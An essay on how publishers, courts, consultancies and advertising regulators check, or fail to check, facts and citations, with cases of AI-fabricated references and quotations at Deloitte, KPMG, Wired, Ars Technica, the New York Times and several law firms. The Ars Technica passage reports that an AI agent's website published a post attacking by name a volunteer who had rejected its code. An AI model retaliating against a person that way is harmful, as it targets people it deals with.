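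If Deloitte could replace its sources without changing any findings, those sources did little to support the findings. They made the report look better researched, which is laundering. In the June Statement of Assurance, *Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025), Deloitte told everyone except the Australian government not to rely on its work. Yet DEWR published the review on its website, where welfare recipients and their advocates could reasonably take it as evidence about the system that stops recipients' payments.

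### Auditing the controls

Michael Power, an accounting scholar at the London School of Economics, offered a more general explanation for failures like this in *The Audit Society* (1997). He was writing about Britain, where governments had extended auditing from company accounts to hospitals, schools and universities. An auditor can't re-examine every treatment or lesson, and often lacks the expertise to judge them. So the auditor examines the organisation's system of control, checking whether it has procedures and whether its records show staff following them.

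Organisations respond by producing the procedures and records that auditors want to see. The audit can then reassure the public while revealing little about the treatments or lessons themselves. Failures do not necessarily discredit auditing, because people can always blame a poor audit and ask for a better one.

Deloitte's review of the framework fits this argument only in part. Its team compared software code with legislation, which examines the system much more directly than reading a department's account of its own controls. But examining a system's rules is different from examining the penalties people received. The Antipoverty Centre, an advocacy group, complained in *Second damning report in two weeks exposes government's wilful negligence* that the review's scope excluded inconsistencies in how outside providers applied suspensions.

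Power's argument fits the aftermath better. Rishniw asked Deloitte to publish a statement of "the process undertaken to verify citations and references", and Deloitte replied that a review had taken place under its chief risk officer. DEWR learned about the control from this assurance, but the references produced under it still contained errors.

Before publication, DEWR seems to have checked neither Deloitte's controls nor the truth of the references. The released emails from July deal with links, page numbers and deadlines. That is simple trust in a supplier, and we don't need Power's theory to explain it. The effort of direct inspection doesn't excuse it either, since a few officials later checked the references in what Karp describes as a quick review. Checking Deloitte's analysis of the code would have been far harder, and DEWR may have had little choice but to rely on the firm's methods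 for that part.

### KPMG and a draft policy on AI

Other consultancies have had the same trouble. KPMG International published *Total Experience*, a report on customer service and AI agents, in October 2025. GPTZero's 2026 investigation, *Chasing the Hallucinations*, found that only five of the report's 45 citations accurately identified a real source. Another 28 had paraphrased titles or false details, and 12 were too vague to trace.

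GPTZero sells a citation checker, so it benefits from finding bad citations. It says the tool catches 99 of 100 flawed citations but has a higher false-positive rate than miss rate, because it flags anything it can't verify online. But according to The Decoder's *KPMG fabricated AI case studies in a report*, the *Financial Times* verified the errors, and UBS, the NHS, Swiss Federal Railways and Transport for London disputed what KPMG had written about them.

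Like the Carney footnote, many of the KPMG citations give a real source the wrong title. GPTZero rejects "formatting issues" as an excuse, and its comparison of sources with claims supports this. Of the 33 sources it could match, 12 supported KPMG's claim, seven partly supported it and 14 did not. The "agents" in a Microsoft article about the telecoms company KPN were people. The citation for UBS gave the correct title of a real article, but the article did not describe AI agents. Checking that each source exists would catch an invented book but not the UBS citation.

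KPMG withdrew the report. In City AM's *KPMG report on AI found riddled with AI hallucinations*, a spokesperson said the firm expected staff to follow its AI guidelines, "including human oversight to validate content". Deloitte had similar guidelines and training.

South Africa's government had to withdraw its draft national policy on AI for similar reasons. The Cabinet approved the draft, according to Nozulela (2026), and the government published it for comment on 10 April 2026. The news outlet News24 then discovered that several of the academic journals the draft cited were fictitious (ITWeb, 2026). According to the law firm DLA Piper (2026), at least 10% of the academic references were fictitious. The ministers who approved the policy presumably concentrated on what it proposed to do and did not expect to have to read the reference list.

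MyJoyOnline reports that Solly Malatsi, the communications minister, thought the most likely explanation was that someone had included AI-generated citations "without proper verification". Deloitte replaced its references and defended its proposals, but Malatsi withdrew the whole draft on 26 April, saying that the failure was "not a mere technical issue" and had compromised the policy's credibility.

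## A freelance writer who did not exist, and the magazines that checked or did not

Some magazines employ people solely to check facts before publication. Poynter (2012), a journalism institute, named Wired among the American titles that still did this rigorously. In May 2025, Wired published a feature by a freelancer called Margaux Blanchard about couples who marry inside games such as Minecraft. The feature cited Jessica Hu, a 34-year-old "digital celebrant" in Chicago. Hu does not seem to exist and, as far as anyone has found, Blanchard does not either.

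Tobitt (2025), in *Wired and Business Insider remove ‘AI-written’ freelance articles*, traced the byline to six publications, including Wired. Business Insider had run two personal essays in April, and the Californian site SFGate had run a feature on Disneyland's "superfans". Index on Censorship, which campaigns for free expression, had published a piece about the difficulties journalists face in Guatemala. The others were Cone, an arts magazine, and Naked Politics, a British site for young people. All six have since taken the articles down, and Wired and Index concluded that AI had written theirs.

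### Pitches that suited the magazine

In a post that Tobitt quotes in *Wired says ‘AI-written’ story did not have ‘proper fact-check process’*, Wired's management said the pitch had "all the hallmarks of a great Wired story", including a quirky subculture, the prospect of good pictures and a larger point about love and identity. During editing, the writer answered notes promptly and amicably. But the article never had a proper fact-check or a "top edit", a reading by a more senior editor, though Wired said first-time contributors should generally get both.

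A chatbot can tailor a pitch to a magazine partly because editors tell writers what they want. A section editor at another magazine told Tobitt that Blanchard's pitch matched what the magazine did but was very general. When the editor asked for a reporting plan, Blanchard sent back the editor's own words and phrases. The editor turned the idea down and, to be helpful, made up an example of what would have worked. Blanchard replied with a plan to interview the made-up example. Such feedback normally improves a story, but here it only gave the writer more to copy.

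### A town that nobody could find

Jacob Furedi, who founded the long-form reporting publication Dispatch, received a pitch from Blanchard at the start of August. It described Gravemont, a former mining town in rural Colorado that had supposedly become a secretive training ground for death investigators. Furedi thought the pitch sounded like ChatGPT but would otherwise have been the "perfect Dispatch pitch". He looked for the town online, found nothing, and asked how Blanchard had heard of it.

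Blanchard used the lack of search results as a selling point, replying that Gravemont "doesn't advertise itself" and that the story had come together from public records requests, former trainees and hints in conference materials. Furedi asked to see the records requests. Blanchard ignored that and proposed spending five to seven days in the town for a fee of $670. On 15 August Furedi accused Blanchard by email of publishing fabricated stories and got no answer. Furedi also alerted Press Gazette, the trade publication that Tobitt writes for.

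Furedi already disliked the prose, so his case doesn't fully separate the effect of checking from the effect of taste. But he couldn't have been sure from the prose alone. Lou Covey, who edits Cyber Protection Magazine, wrote that the AI copy she receives is "completely indistinguishable" from mediocre writing. Furedi could test the claim about a town without Blanchard's help, because towns appear on maps and in public records. "You can't make up a place," he told Tobitt, adding that Blanchard might well get away with an opinion piece or an essay about mental health.

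He was probably right, because searching for a private person is a much weaker test than searching for a town. The SFGate feature quoted Kayla Reed, a Disneyland content creator with more than 100,000 followers. Tobitt's search turned up a real Kayla Reed with 230 followers who had posted about taking her children to Disneyland, and a hurried editor might have stopped there. Plenty of real people also have no online profile, so an editor who rejected every untraceable interviewee would reject many real ones. Sophia Epstein, a former editor at Digital Frontier, dealt with this by asking writers for identification from their interviewees.

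Each published article also made the next pitch more believable. Blanchard sent Furedi the SFGate feature as a sample. Another editor had received two academic papers as samples and discovered that Blanchard had pasted a new name over the real authors' names. That editor admitted that he might have fallen for the pitch if the samples had been articles in well-known titles. Mashable and Fast Company both followed up the Minecraft story, which Mashable called a "charming feature".

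### The payments system asked for a name

Wired became suspicious when Blanchard could not supply enough information for its payments system and insisted on PayPal or a cheque. An editor then ran the article through two AI detectors, and both rated it as probably written by a human. No one looked closely at the story's details until after that. The head of the research desk investigated further, and Wired retracted the article about two weeks after publishing it.

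*AI in journalism* (Tobitt, 2026) reports that the Mississippi Free Press had the same experience in April 2026. Its opinion editor did not suspect a column on the gig economy until the author sent an invoice under a different name. The author's social media links turned out to be dead, and the portrait was AI-generated.

A good pitch has no effect on a payments system, which can block the fee, but in both cases the article had already been published. Asking for the same details when commissioning an article would add little work. It wouldn't stop a writer with a real bank account from inventing interviewees, as Buscaglia's supplement showed.

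At first, Wired said publicly only that the article did not meet its editorial standards. Blanchard kept pitching, and Business Insider left its two Blanchard essays up until 19 August, when it removed them within two and a half hours of hearing from Press Gazette. It eventually removed 38 essays because of doubts about their authors. A plainer notice from Wired might have led Business Insider to start looking for such essays months earlier.

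### How a checking department works

If Wired had sent the Minecraft story to a checker, Blanchard would first have had to hand over the reporting behind it. *We need fact-checkers more than ever. Here's how to work with one* (Cross, 2025) lists the materials a writer must submit: contact details for everyone interviewed, recordings and transcripts, copies of all documents, and the working behind any calculation. A writer who describes someone's blue dress must also submit a photograph of it.

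Rolzhausen (2023), in *Word by Word, Line by Line*, describes the next steps at The Atlantic, using part of a 2015 feature about Islamic State as an example. She reads the piece several times, goes through the sources with the author, and asks what worries the author most. Then she underlines every fact that needs checking in red pencil and marks the legally risky passages. She writes a script before calling difficult sources, and ticks each fact once she has confirmed it.

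The feature attributed one claim to friends of Musa Cerantonio, an Australian known for guiding foreigners to Islamic State. Cerantonio told Rolzhausen that the person in question was somebody he communicated with in chat rooms, not a friend, and the author changed the line. Rolzhausen also consulted an Islamic State supporter and a Princeton scholar, both of whom thought a phrase in the same paragraph was too strong. Any remaining problems go back to the author, preferably with alternative wording.

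Magazines differ in how they check quotations. Rolzhausen reviews quotations with the people quoted, although the magazine doesn't have to cut what they object to. Canby, the head of The New Yorker's fact-checking department, says in his 2002 lecture *Fact-Checking at The New Yorker* that his checkers never read people their quotations, because speakers who dislike how they sound will deny meaning what they said. The checkers go over the information in the quotation instead.

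For a long time they did this without seeing the writer's notes. Then Jeffrey Masson, a psychoanalyst, sued The New Yorker and its writer Janet Malcolm, alleging that Malcolm had altered and fabricated his words. A court cleared Malcolm of libel in 1994, and the magazine began to require notes, tapes and transcripts. Canby prefers to have the notes and call the source as well, because notes can also be wrong. A reporter writing by hand can't keep up with speech and writes down a condensed version.

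The checker usually cannot hold a story unless the editor agrees. According to GIJN, a network for investigative journalists, the checker normally reports which changes are necessary and why, the story's editors decide which to make, and the draft then goes to the lawyers and the copy desk.

Rolling Stone's editors did not check whether "A Rape on Campus", an account of a gang rape at the University of Virginia, was true before they published it in 2014. The main assailant did not exist. According to *Who Fact-Checks*, a teaching module from the KSJ Fact Checking Project, the magazine gave its checker no authority to make decisions and ignored the checker's concerns throughout. A jury later awarded a former associate dean a reported $3 million over the article.

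### Evidence supplied by the writer

A checker who starts from the writer's file is partly relying on the writer. Stephen Glass exploited this at The New Republic in the 1990s. He had once run the magazine's checking department, so he knew what evidence his former colleagues would ask for. He faked voicemail messages, business cards and a website for a company that did not exist. According to WNYC Studios' *Check Yourself*, when the checkers asked who had given him a quotation, he would say he couldn't tell them. He invented all or part of dozens of stories, and Harper's and Rolling Stone, which also had checkers, published some of his fabrications. The journalist who caught him, Adam Penenberg, worked for Forbes.com.

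*Who Fact-Checks* suggests that the internet would make this a little harder today. That is surely true for companies and towns, but a chatbot can now write an interview transcript in a minute, and dishonest writers still fake supporting evidence. In June 2025 The Grind, a Toronto magazine, challenged the writers of several articles that its editors suspected were AI-written. Some responded with fake phone numbers and addresses for their supposed interviewees. Calling a number the writer supplied is not an independent check, so the checker has to find the person by some other route, such as an employer's switchboard.

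Nicholas Hune-Brown, executive editor of The Local in Toronto, checked the sources of a freelancer called Victoria Goldiee. A doctor she claimed to have interviewed for The Local said that they had never spoken. Hune-Brown then contacted people quoted in her published work, who also denied speaking to her. Four publications, including The Guardian, took articles down. The people were real, so a search for their names would not have revealed the problem.

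### Two trusted reporters

Wired's rule of giving first-time contributors more scrutiny is sensible when the risk is an unknown writer. It would not have helped with two false quotations in early 2026, which came from a senior AI reporter at the technology site Ars Technica and The New York Times's Canada bureau chief.

On Friday 13 February, Ars Technica published a story about Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain a popular charting library for programmers. Shambaugh had rejected a code change from what he took to be an AI agent, and a blog post attacking him by name then appeared on the agent's website. 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* reproduces a thoughtful remark about the boundary between "human intent and machine output", one of the quotations that Ars attributed to Shambaugh's blog. The remark was not on the blog,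 and Shambaugh had never spoken to Ars.

Benj Edwards, who co-wrote the article, took responsibility. He was working in bed with a fever and had tried an experimental AI tool meant to extract exact passages from Shambaugh's post. The tool refused because the post described harassment, so Edwards pasted the text into ChatGPT to find out why. He ended up with a paraphrase, mistook it for Shambaugh's own words, and did not check it against the post. Harrison Dupré reports in *Ars Technica Fires Reporter After AI Controversy Involving Fabricated Quotes* that the other author had no role in the error. Ars pulled the article the same day, and Edwards had lost his job by the end of the month.

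The Times article, published on 14 April, was about Prime Minister Mark Carney securing a majority with the help of MPs who had changed parties. Matina Stevis-Gridneff, the bureau chief, quoted the Conservative leader, Pierre Poilievre, as saying in March that "these turncoats" should resign that night and run in by-elections the next day. He hadn't said this. On 1 May the Times replaced it with a genuine quotation from an April speech, in which he suggested that constituents should be able to petition to remove an MP who switches parties. The correction describes the false quotation as an AI-generated summary of his views, but it seems to be an inaccurate summary, because it proposes a different remedy in much ruder language.

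*The New York Times Got Caught Using AI Hallucinations in Its Reporting* (Cyca, 2026) includes a fuller explanation from a Times spokesperson. The spokesperson said that the reporter had used AI to find Poilievre's latest remarks, and that the tool had supplied links to a video of a speech along with what looked like transcribed quotations. Checking the quotations against the video would have exposed the error.

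In both cases a paraphrase ended up inside quotation marks, as may also have happened with the judge in Deloitte's report. A paraphrase can be fair, but quotation marks add the claim that somebody used these exact words, and an editor cannot tell from the finished sentence that the claim is false.

### What a call would have cost

Rates for freelance checkers often start at $50 an hour, according to Cross, so a ten-minute call costs a little over $8. A call to Shambaugh would almost certainly have exposed the Ars quotations, since he disowned them as soon as he saw them. But he was hard to reach, and 404 Media tried on the same Friday and got no reply. Searching his blog for the quoted sentence would have taken seconds and required no response from him.

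A call to Poilievre's office would probably have worked too, though less reliably. Canby worries about people who deny what they said, but a press officer might also approve a forceful line that the politician never used. A recording is better evidence of a speech's exact words than the speaker's staff, and watching it takes only as long as the speech. Calls matter most where there is no public record to search. Blanchard's interviewees had supposedly spoken only to Blanchard, so somebody had to try to reach them.

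Steven Rosenbaum's book *The Future of Truth* shows how little other kinds of editing help. In *I wrote The Future of Truth and then found to my alarm* (2026), Rosenbaum says the book went through five editorial rounds and more than 4,000 tracked changes, and that editors and proofreaders challenged citations. It still came out in May 2026 with 26 faulty quotations, including one attributed to the journalist Kara Swisher that she never said. For the new edition, Rosenbaum texted her to confirm the corrected quotation. By his account, the editing caught errors that "announced themselves", such as dead links, but missed some that read cleanly.

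### Checking on a daily deadline

Full checking is slow and expensive. Canby and a colleague once spent two months checking The New Yorker's excerpts from a book about Vietnam by Neil Sheehan, whose sources filled 25 filing cabinets, and found nothing to correct. The magazine's checking department had eight checkers before Tina Brown became editor in 1992, and McIntosh's *What's a Fact Anyway* puts the number at nearly 30. GIJN says full-time checkers are now rare because newsroom budgets have shrunk, and that reporters are commonly responsible for checking their own stories.

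A publisher that fully checked its cheap articles would spend more on the checker than on the writer. An eight-hour day of checking at $50 an hour costs $400, while Business Insider reportedly pays $230 for a commission and Naked Politics paid Blanchard £75.

Newspapers also argue that they can correct mistakes quickly. A magazine may need two months or more to print a correction, as *Who Fact-Checks* points out, so it has more reason to get things right beforehand. But a quick correction requires somebody to notice the error and tell the right person. The day after publication, a reader called Iris replied to Stevis-Gridneff's post on Bluesky, saying that she had looked through Poilievre's March speeches and couldn't find the quotation. The Times didn't correct the article until 1 May, and told Cyca that the reporter did not use Bluesky regularly.

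A better answer to the cost objection is to check less. GIJN suggests priorities for a limited check, starting with damaging statements about people and including statistics and the spelling of names. For text that AI may have helped produce, editors could check just names, quotations and whether sources exist. A junior editor can find out whether a sentence appears in a blog post, whether a town is on the map, or whether an interviewee remembers the interview. The first two checks take minutes and would have caught the Ars quotation and Gravemont. Similar searches would have caught most of the errors in "Heat Index".

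A failed check of this kind need not delay the whole article. If nobody could find Poilievre's words before the deadline, the Times could have cut the quotation and still reported Carney's majority. The check is harder to apply when the whole article depends on its interviewees, as the Minecraft feature did, but features seldom have to run the same day.

A limited check would miss a real source that doesn't support the claim, like KPMG's citation for UBS, and a real expert who is quoted accurately but is wrong. It also wouldn't help much with first-person essays, such as Blanchard's two at Business Insider, where the only source is the author. Confirming the author's identity would at least have stopped Blanchard's essays.

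Ars Technica tightened its rules for reporters. Its updated policy, which Tobitt quotes, forbids using AI tools to "generate, extract, or summarise" material that an article then attributes to a named source. The rule covers the step where Edwards went wrong, but it leaves compliance to the reporter, and Edwards believed he was following the policy Ars already had. Pixel Envy's *An Ars Technica Reporter Blamed A.I. Tools for Fabricating Quotes* calls instead for a process that confirms the reporting is accurate whatever tools the reporter used. The Times's rules already required journalists to vet the facts and editors to review the result. Pugliese's *NYT just sent a memo to all freelancers on use of A.I* reports that after its correction, the paper emailed its freelancers what it called a periodic reminder of its AI policy, although a bureau chief had made the mistake.

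## Court filings, where an opponent has a reason to check

The reader who questioned The New York Times's quotation from Pierre Poilievre had nothing to gain by it. In a lawsuit, each side pays lawyers to find fault with the other's papers, and showing that an opponent cited a nonexistent case can win a motion. Citations are usually easy to check because they give the volume and page where anyone can read the decision. Each filing also carries the signature of a lawyer whom the judge can punish.

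Even so, in April 2025 lawyers from two firms filed a ten-page brief in *Lacey v. State Farm*, a case in federal court in California. About nine of its 27 citations were wrong.

### Who checked the outline

Jackie Lacey was suing State Farm over its handling of an insurance claim. State Farm had withheld documents as legally privileged, and the court had appointed Michael Wilner, a retired magistrate judge, as special master to deal with such disputes. After a hearing on 7 April, he asked both sides for a brief on whether he should inspect some of the documents privately.

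The U.S. District Court for the Central District of California (2025) published Wilner's sanctions order with the lawyers' sworn declarations, which make unusually clear what each of them reviewed. Trent Copeland, a partner at Ellis George, was busy preparing for another trial. He gathered notes using Google Gemini and two AI tools made for lawyers, CoCounsel and Westlaw Precision. On 9 April he emailed an outline containing case citations to Ryan Keech and Keian Vahedy at K&L Gates, without mentioning AI. He later couldn't say whether a tool had returned false information or he had copied something wrongly. Even tools made for lawyers can hallucinate. A 2025 study cited in UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) found hallucination rates of 17% to 33% in leading legal research products.

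| Lawyer | What he reviewed | What he assumed |
|---|---|---|
| Vahedy, the associate who wrote the draft | The cases he had found himself | Ellis George had already checked the outline's citations |
| Keech, a partner at K&L Gates | Whether the request was well tailored and the examples apt | Somebody would check the citations before filing |
| Copeland, who signed the brief | The draft and its revisions, which he approved | The people drafting the brief would check the citations |

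Vahedy confirmed on Westlaw, a legal database, that each case he had found was valid and supported his point. By Copeland's account, the drafting team had added most of the brief's authorities. But Vahedy had once worked at Ellis George and trusted its standards, so he did not check the citations in its outline, which most needed checking. K&L Gates' block on its lawyers using AI tools without training did not affect an outline emailed by a trusted firm.

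### Two bad citations and the rest of the brief

Wilner received the brief around noon on 14 April and went onto Westlaw to read some of the decisions it cited. He could not find one, *Booth v. Allstate*, by citation or by name. Another, *National Steel Products*, was real but did not contain the long passage the brief quoted. At about four o'clock he emailed Lacey's lawyers to ask about both.

Two hours later they sent a revised brief that dropped *Booth* and replaced the false quotation with a genuine one, though with the wrong page number. Vahedy wrote in the covering email that the two references had been "inadvertently included". About half a dozen AI errors remained, apparently including *Davis v. City of Santa Ana*, another nonexistent case, which Wilner hadn't asked about.

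The lawyers had treated his two examples as the whole problem. Keech said he was confident there were no other errors, and Vahedy checked only the replacements. Nine of the 27 citations were faulty. Looking up five at random would have had about an 89% chance of finding at least one faulty citation, but only about a one-in-three chance of finding either of the two nonexistent cases. A spot check is therefore a good way to learn that a brief needs a full check, but it is a poor substitute for doing one.

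Wilner then ordered Copeland or Keech to review every citation personally and explain under oath what had happened. All three lawyers did so, and their lists of errors are almost word for word the same. Copeland said he had compared his findings with his colleagues'. That was sensible, but it makes the three sworn checks weaker evidence than three independent ones would be.

In his order of 5 May, Wilner threw out Lacey's supplemental briefs and refused the disclosure she had sought. He also ordered the two firms to pay $31,100, about $26,100 for his own fees and $5,000 towards State Farm's costs. He penalised no individual, calling the affair a "collective debacle". Lacey, who was not at fault, paid none of the money but lost the dispute over the documents.

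The lawyers argued that their points of law were sound even where the cases were not. Wilner had noticed this himself but still thought it a weak defence. He wrote that he had been "persuaded (or at least intrigued)" by the authorities and had looked them up, and that the false material had almost ended up in a judicial order. His account suggests that he discovered *Booth* was invented because it fit the argument so well that he wanted to read it. He might not have looked up a less interesting invention, and he did not ask about *Davis*.

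### What the other side adds

State Farm's lawyers played no part in discovering the errors. Both sides filed on the same day and neither could reply, so a careful judge reviewed the filing from Lacey's lawyers, but no opponent answered it. Usually the other side does answer, and its lawyers are well placed to check the filing independently and would be glad to find a mistake.

Opposing lawyers may also get paid for checking. Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K* reports that a New York federal judge ended a case over a lawyer's false citations, then ordered him to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered them. Opponents check government lawyers' filings too. In *Fivehouse v. U.S. Department of Defense* (2026), the court acted on the opposing party's allegations and found that a federal prosecutor, Rudy Renfer, had filed a brief with fabricated quotations.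 It limited the penalty to a public reprimand because his career had already suffered.

However, an opponent who finds false material in a filing cannot block it, and can only tell the judge and hope that the other side withdraws it. *NCOSE Lawyers Got Caught Citing Fake Cases* (Masnick, 2026) describes a Nevada case in which the other side did not. Lawyers from the National Center on Sexual Exploitation, a campaign group, represented a woman suing Nevada brothels. Their local colleague, Guinasso, used AI on a motion asking the judge to reconsider an earlier ruling. One defendant, Bistro, spent much of its response listing false citations. The plaintiff's side called this quibbling and filed a reply that contained misquotations of its own, which Bistro also reported.

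About a month later, one of the campaign group's lawyers drafted an amended motion. It still cited a nonexistent case, *Cross*, and a real case for a point that the decision does not address. Both citations were meant to show that a contract obtained by threats is void under Nevada law. Lacey's lawyers could say that other cases supported them, but the plaintiff's new local lawyer in Nevada admitted that he could find no state law for the argument. The group's lawyers told Judge Andrew Gordon that they had never read Bistro's response. He struck the false filings, denied the motion and ordered the group and Guinasso's firm to pay Bistro's legal fees.

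Being caught doesn't always make lawyers more careful. *Beyond the Mirage*, from the New York State Bar Association, describes a foreclosure appeal in which opposing counsel found six nonexistent cases in the opening brief. The same side's later filings added more, bringing the total to 23 fake citations.

### Two judges' rulings

In the summer of 2025, two federal judges withdrew their own rulings. Both explained the withdrawals in letters that the courts' administrative office passed to Senator Charles Grassley. They said that draft opinions in their chambers normally go through several levels of review, including cite-checking tools.

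An intern working for Judge Julien Neals in New Jersey used ChatGPT to research an opinion in a shareholders' suit against the company CorMedix. According to Neals (2025), this broke a chambers policy that he had only stated verbally. Wingate (2025) reports that one of Judge Henry Wingate's law clerks in Mississippi used Perplexity, an AI search tool, to help draft an order that paused a state law against diversity programmes in public schools. In each case an early draft went onto the public record without the usual review. However thorough that review was, it was not a blocking check, because staff could miss it by posting the wrong file.

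CorMedix's lawyers then checked the opinion and wrote to Neals on 22 July, three weeks after it appeared. According to Grassley's (2025) summary of the letter, the opinion attributed statements to the defendants that they said they had never made, attributed quotations to decisions that did not contain them, and misstated the outcomes of other cases. By then, according to an article reposted by Xira, shareholders in a suit involving another company, Outlook Therapeutics, had already cited the opinion as precedent.

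Mississippi's lawyers were quicker, and Wingate replaced his order within three days. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Scrutinizes Federal Judges Apparent AI Use in Drafting Error-Ridden Rulings* lists the errors they found, including a misquoted statute and four people who appear nowhere in the case. A defendant whose statute has just been suspended has good reason to read the order closely. The Australian department that paid for Deloitte's report had no such reason to disprove the quotation that the report attributed to a judge.

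Wingate now has a second clerk review every draft independently, and his staff print each cited case from Westlaw and attach it. The printing requirement is clever because nobody can print a case that does not exist. It would not have caught the four unknown people, though the second clerk might have.

### What a signature is worth

Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer who signs a filing certifies that, to the best of their knowledge after a reasonable inquiry, its legal contentions are warranted. The idea is that a lawyer with something to lose will make that inquiry. In *Lacey*, K&L Gates argued that it should not be sanctioned because it had neither signed nor filed the brief. Ellis George pointed out that Copeland, who signed the brief, was not its main drafter. The signing requirement gave K&L Gates an excuse and did not make Copeland look anything up.

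In *Lifetime Well LLC v. IBSpot.com Inc* (Kearney, 2026), a Pennsylvania judge dealt with a lawyer who had signed a brief without reading the case law. The judge's staff caught at least eight false citations in it. A Delaware court found false authorities in a brief that local counsel said he had received at the last minute. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports $3,000 sanctions against two other lawyers and none against him, because he had taken responsibility despite receiving the brief late. Sparing him seems humane, but it also makes it a little safer for lawyers to sign briefs they haven't read.

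Signatures are more useful after something has gone wrong. Wilner could demand a sworn account from named people within three days, whereas nobody outside King Features has established who, if anyone, edited "Heat Index". UNC Law Library mentions a new state court rule that requires filers to verify that their authorities exist and are accurately cited. This is more specific than Rule 11, but it is still a promise from the author, and printed copies of the cases would be better evidence.

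### Counting the cases that someone caught

Damien Charlotin, who teaches legal data analysis in Paris, began a database of court decisions about AI fabrications in April 2025. It held 690 cases that December (eDiscovery Today, *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They're Speeding Up…A Lot*, 2025) and 2,334 by late November 2026 (Robert, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*, 2026). A separate British tracker reached 100 suspected and confirmed cases in October (Lee, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, 2026). The United States has no official figure for comparison because the courts' administrative office did not systematically track such incidents nationally, according to its head (Conrad, 2025).

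Charlotin warns in *AI Hallucination Cases* that the database does not cover every fake citation, and that in a few entries the use of AI is alleged but unconfirmed. A false citation enters the database only if somebody notices it and a judge then writes about it. The 2,334 recorded cases imply about 2,600 affected filings if courts and opponents catch 90% of them, and more than 23,000 if they catch 10%. Because the count is consistent with either rate, it can prove that the problem is real and widespread but can't show how well courts catch it.

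The trend is also hard to read. Robert gives 462 cases for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 so far for the fourth. Charlotin attributes the fall largely to better AI tools, and thinks there aren't that many cases, all things considered. He may well be right, but part of the fall could reflect delays in adding cases to the database. If those four figures, which total 1,390, cover the whole database by date of decision, the other 944 cases date from before 2026. Yet the database held only 690 in mid-December 2025. Most of the 254 extra cases were probably added late, and the counts for recent quarters may also rise.

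A federal appeals court observed in February that the errors now often take the form of false quotations or misstatements of law (quoted in Calvert 2026, *A Ceaseless Struggle*). A reader has to open the real case to discover a false quotation, so a falling count of errors could partly mean that fewer people are noticing them.

### When nobody looks

Checking the 27 citations in Lacey's brief would take two and a quarter hours at five minutes each. That would be a small expense for State Farm, whose lawyers put the cost of their own brief and one hearing at nearly $25,000. A tenant or debtor without a lawyer may not have access to a legal database or know that a citation can be false. UIC Law Library's *Hallucinated Law vs. the Duty to Verify* calls reviewing the other side's citations a professional obligation, but that obligation binds only professionals. Cases where a weaker party failed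 to check are also the least likely to reach Charlotin's database.

Having lawyers on both sides doesn't always ensure that filings are checked. In June 2026 a federal judge in Mississippi sanctioned lawyers for both parties to a contract dispute because each side had filed AI fabrications. That leaves the court to do the checking. Judge Vernon Oliver, who found 16 errors in one lawyer's motions, complains in Law360's *Atty Faces Sanctions Over Fake Quotes In Taco TM Fight* that courts must either spend "substantial resources verifying fabricated material" or risk relying on it.

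Wilner hoped that losing a motion would deter other lawyers, but there is little sign of that so far. TCPAWorld (2026) describes a court that consulted Charlotin's figures while choosing a penalty and found that cases involving American lawyers had risen from 239 in February to 434 in June. The court concluded that neither a reprimand nor a fine would be enough for the lawyer before it. But harsher penalties can only deter people who know they are taking a risk. Copeland had read the California bar's guidance on AI, knew that he had to double-check his sources, and believed that his notes were accurate. Sanctions seem more likely to work on firms, which can require one named person to open every cited case before filing.

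## Advertising: evidence before broadcast, or a check against platform policy

A company that advertises on British television has to produce evidence for its claims before the commercial airs, whereas Lacey's lawyers had to account for the cases in their brief after filing it. If a company claims in a commercial that its toothpaste removes 90% of plaque, Clearcast, a clearance body owned by broadcasters, will want to see the study before a channel shows it. The same commercial could be running on Facebook within a day, and the platform's review probably wouldn't check the plaque claim.

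### From script to finished film

Under rule 3.9 of the UK Code of Broadcast Advertising, broadcasters "must hold documentary evidence to prove claims" that viewers are likely to regard as objective and that evidence could settle. The trade calls this evidence substantiation. The Advertising Standards Authority (ASA) applies the code when it rules on complaints. Because the duty falls on broadcasters, a company other than the advertiser has a reason to ask for the evidence.

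Clearance has three stages, according to Clearcast's *In-Depth Guide to Ad Clearance*. The advertising agency first uploads a script with every spoken word, a description of the pictures and all on-screen text, along with evidence for any claims. A Clearcast employee compares the script with the code and lists the claims that need support. This takes about three working days, or longer if a claim is scientific or technical, because a consultant may read the evidence and advise how far it supports the claim. If a point needs more discussion, a daily meeting of managers decides it. In rare cases, the point goes to a monthly committee that includes broadcasters and members of the trade bodies for agencies and advertisers.

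Once Clearcast has approved the script, the agency makes the film and can choose to submit a rough cut. Clearcast staff meet at ten each morning to watch what has arrived. Their checks include whether the small print is big enough and stays on screen long enough to read. Finally, the agency uploads the finished commercial. Software tests the sound, the length and whether the pictures are safe for viewers with photosensitive epilepsy, and the agency's contact at Clearcast does a final check. Clearcast's *Clearance Process* advises agencies to allow at least two weeks.

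Most of the truth checking happens at the script stage. The later viewings are mainly fitness checks, but staff also compare the film with the approved script, so an agency can't easily slip in a new claim after Clearcast has assessed the evidence. But if an agency is in a hurry, Clearcast may, for a fee, clear a commercial provisionally so that it can air while the full review continues.

Clearcast wants more evidence for some claims than for others. Its *NOG 3. Misleading Advertising* says that a medical claim going beyond the product's official summary should be supported by peer-reviewed studies or equivalent data. For a price claim, Clearcast asks for written confirmation that the price is accurate. If neither of Clearcast's standard forms suits the claim, the advertiser writes a document on its own headed paper and has a senior person sign it. Clearcast's approval can therefore rest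 on either a scientist's reading of a clinical trial or the advertiser's word.

Clearcast shares this evidence only with consultants, broadcasters and regulators. Anyone can look up a case that a lawyer cites, but a viewer who doubts the toothpaste claim has to complain to the ASA, which can rule against a commercial even if Clearcast has approved it.

### Meta's check against its own rules

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, checks ads against its own policies. According to its *Introduction to the Advertising Standards*, the review relies mainly on automated tools, begins before an ad runs and usually finishes within 24 hours. The tools may check an ad's pictures, text, targeting and linked web page for violations of rules on subjects such as nudity, profanity, weapons and discrimination. Meta may review an ad again after it goes live.

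Some of Meta's rules concern truth, including bans on scams and on content that outside fact-checkers have debunked. But the second ban applies only if a fact-checker has already examined the claim, which is unlikely for a figure that a chatbot has just made up. Meta's description of its review doesn't include a step at which advertisers submit evidence for their claims.

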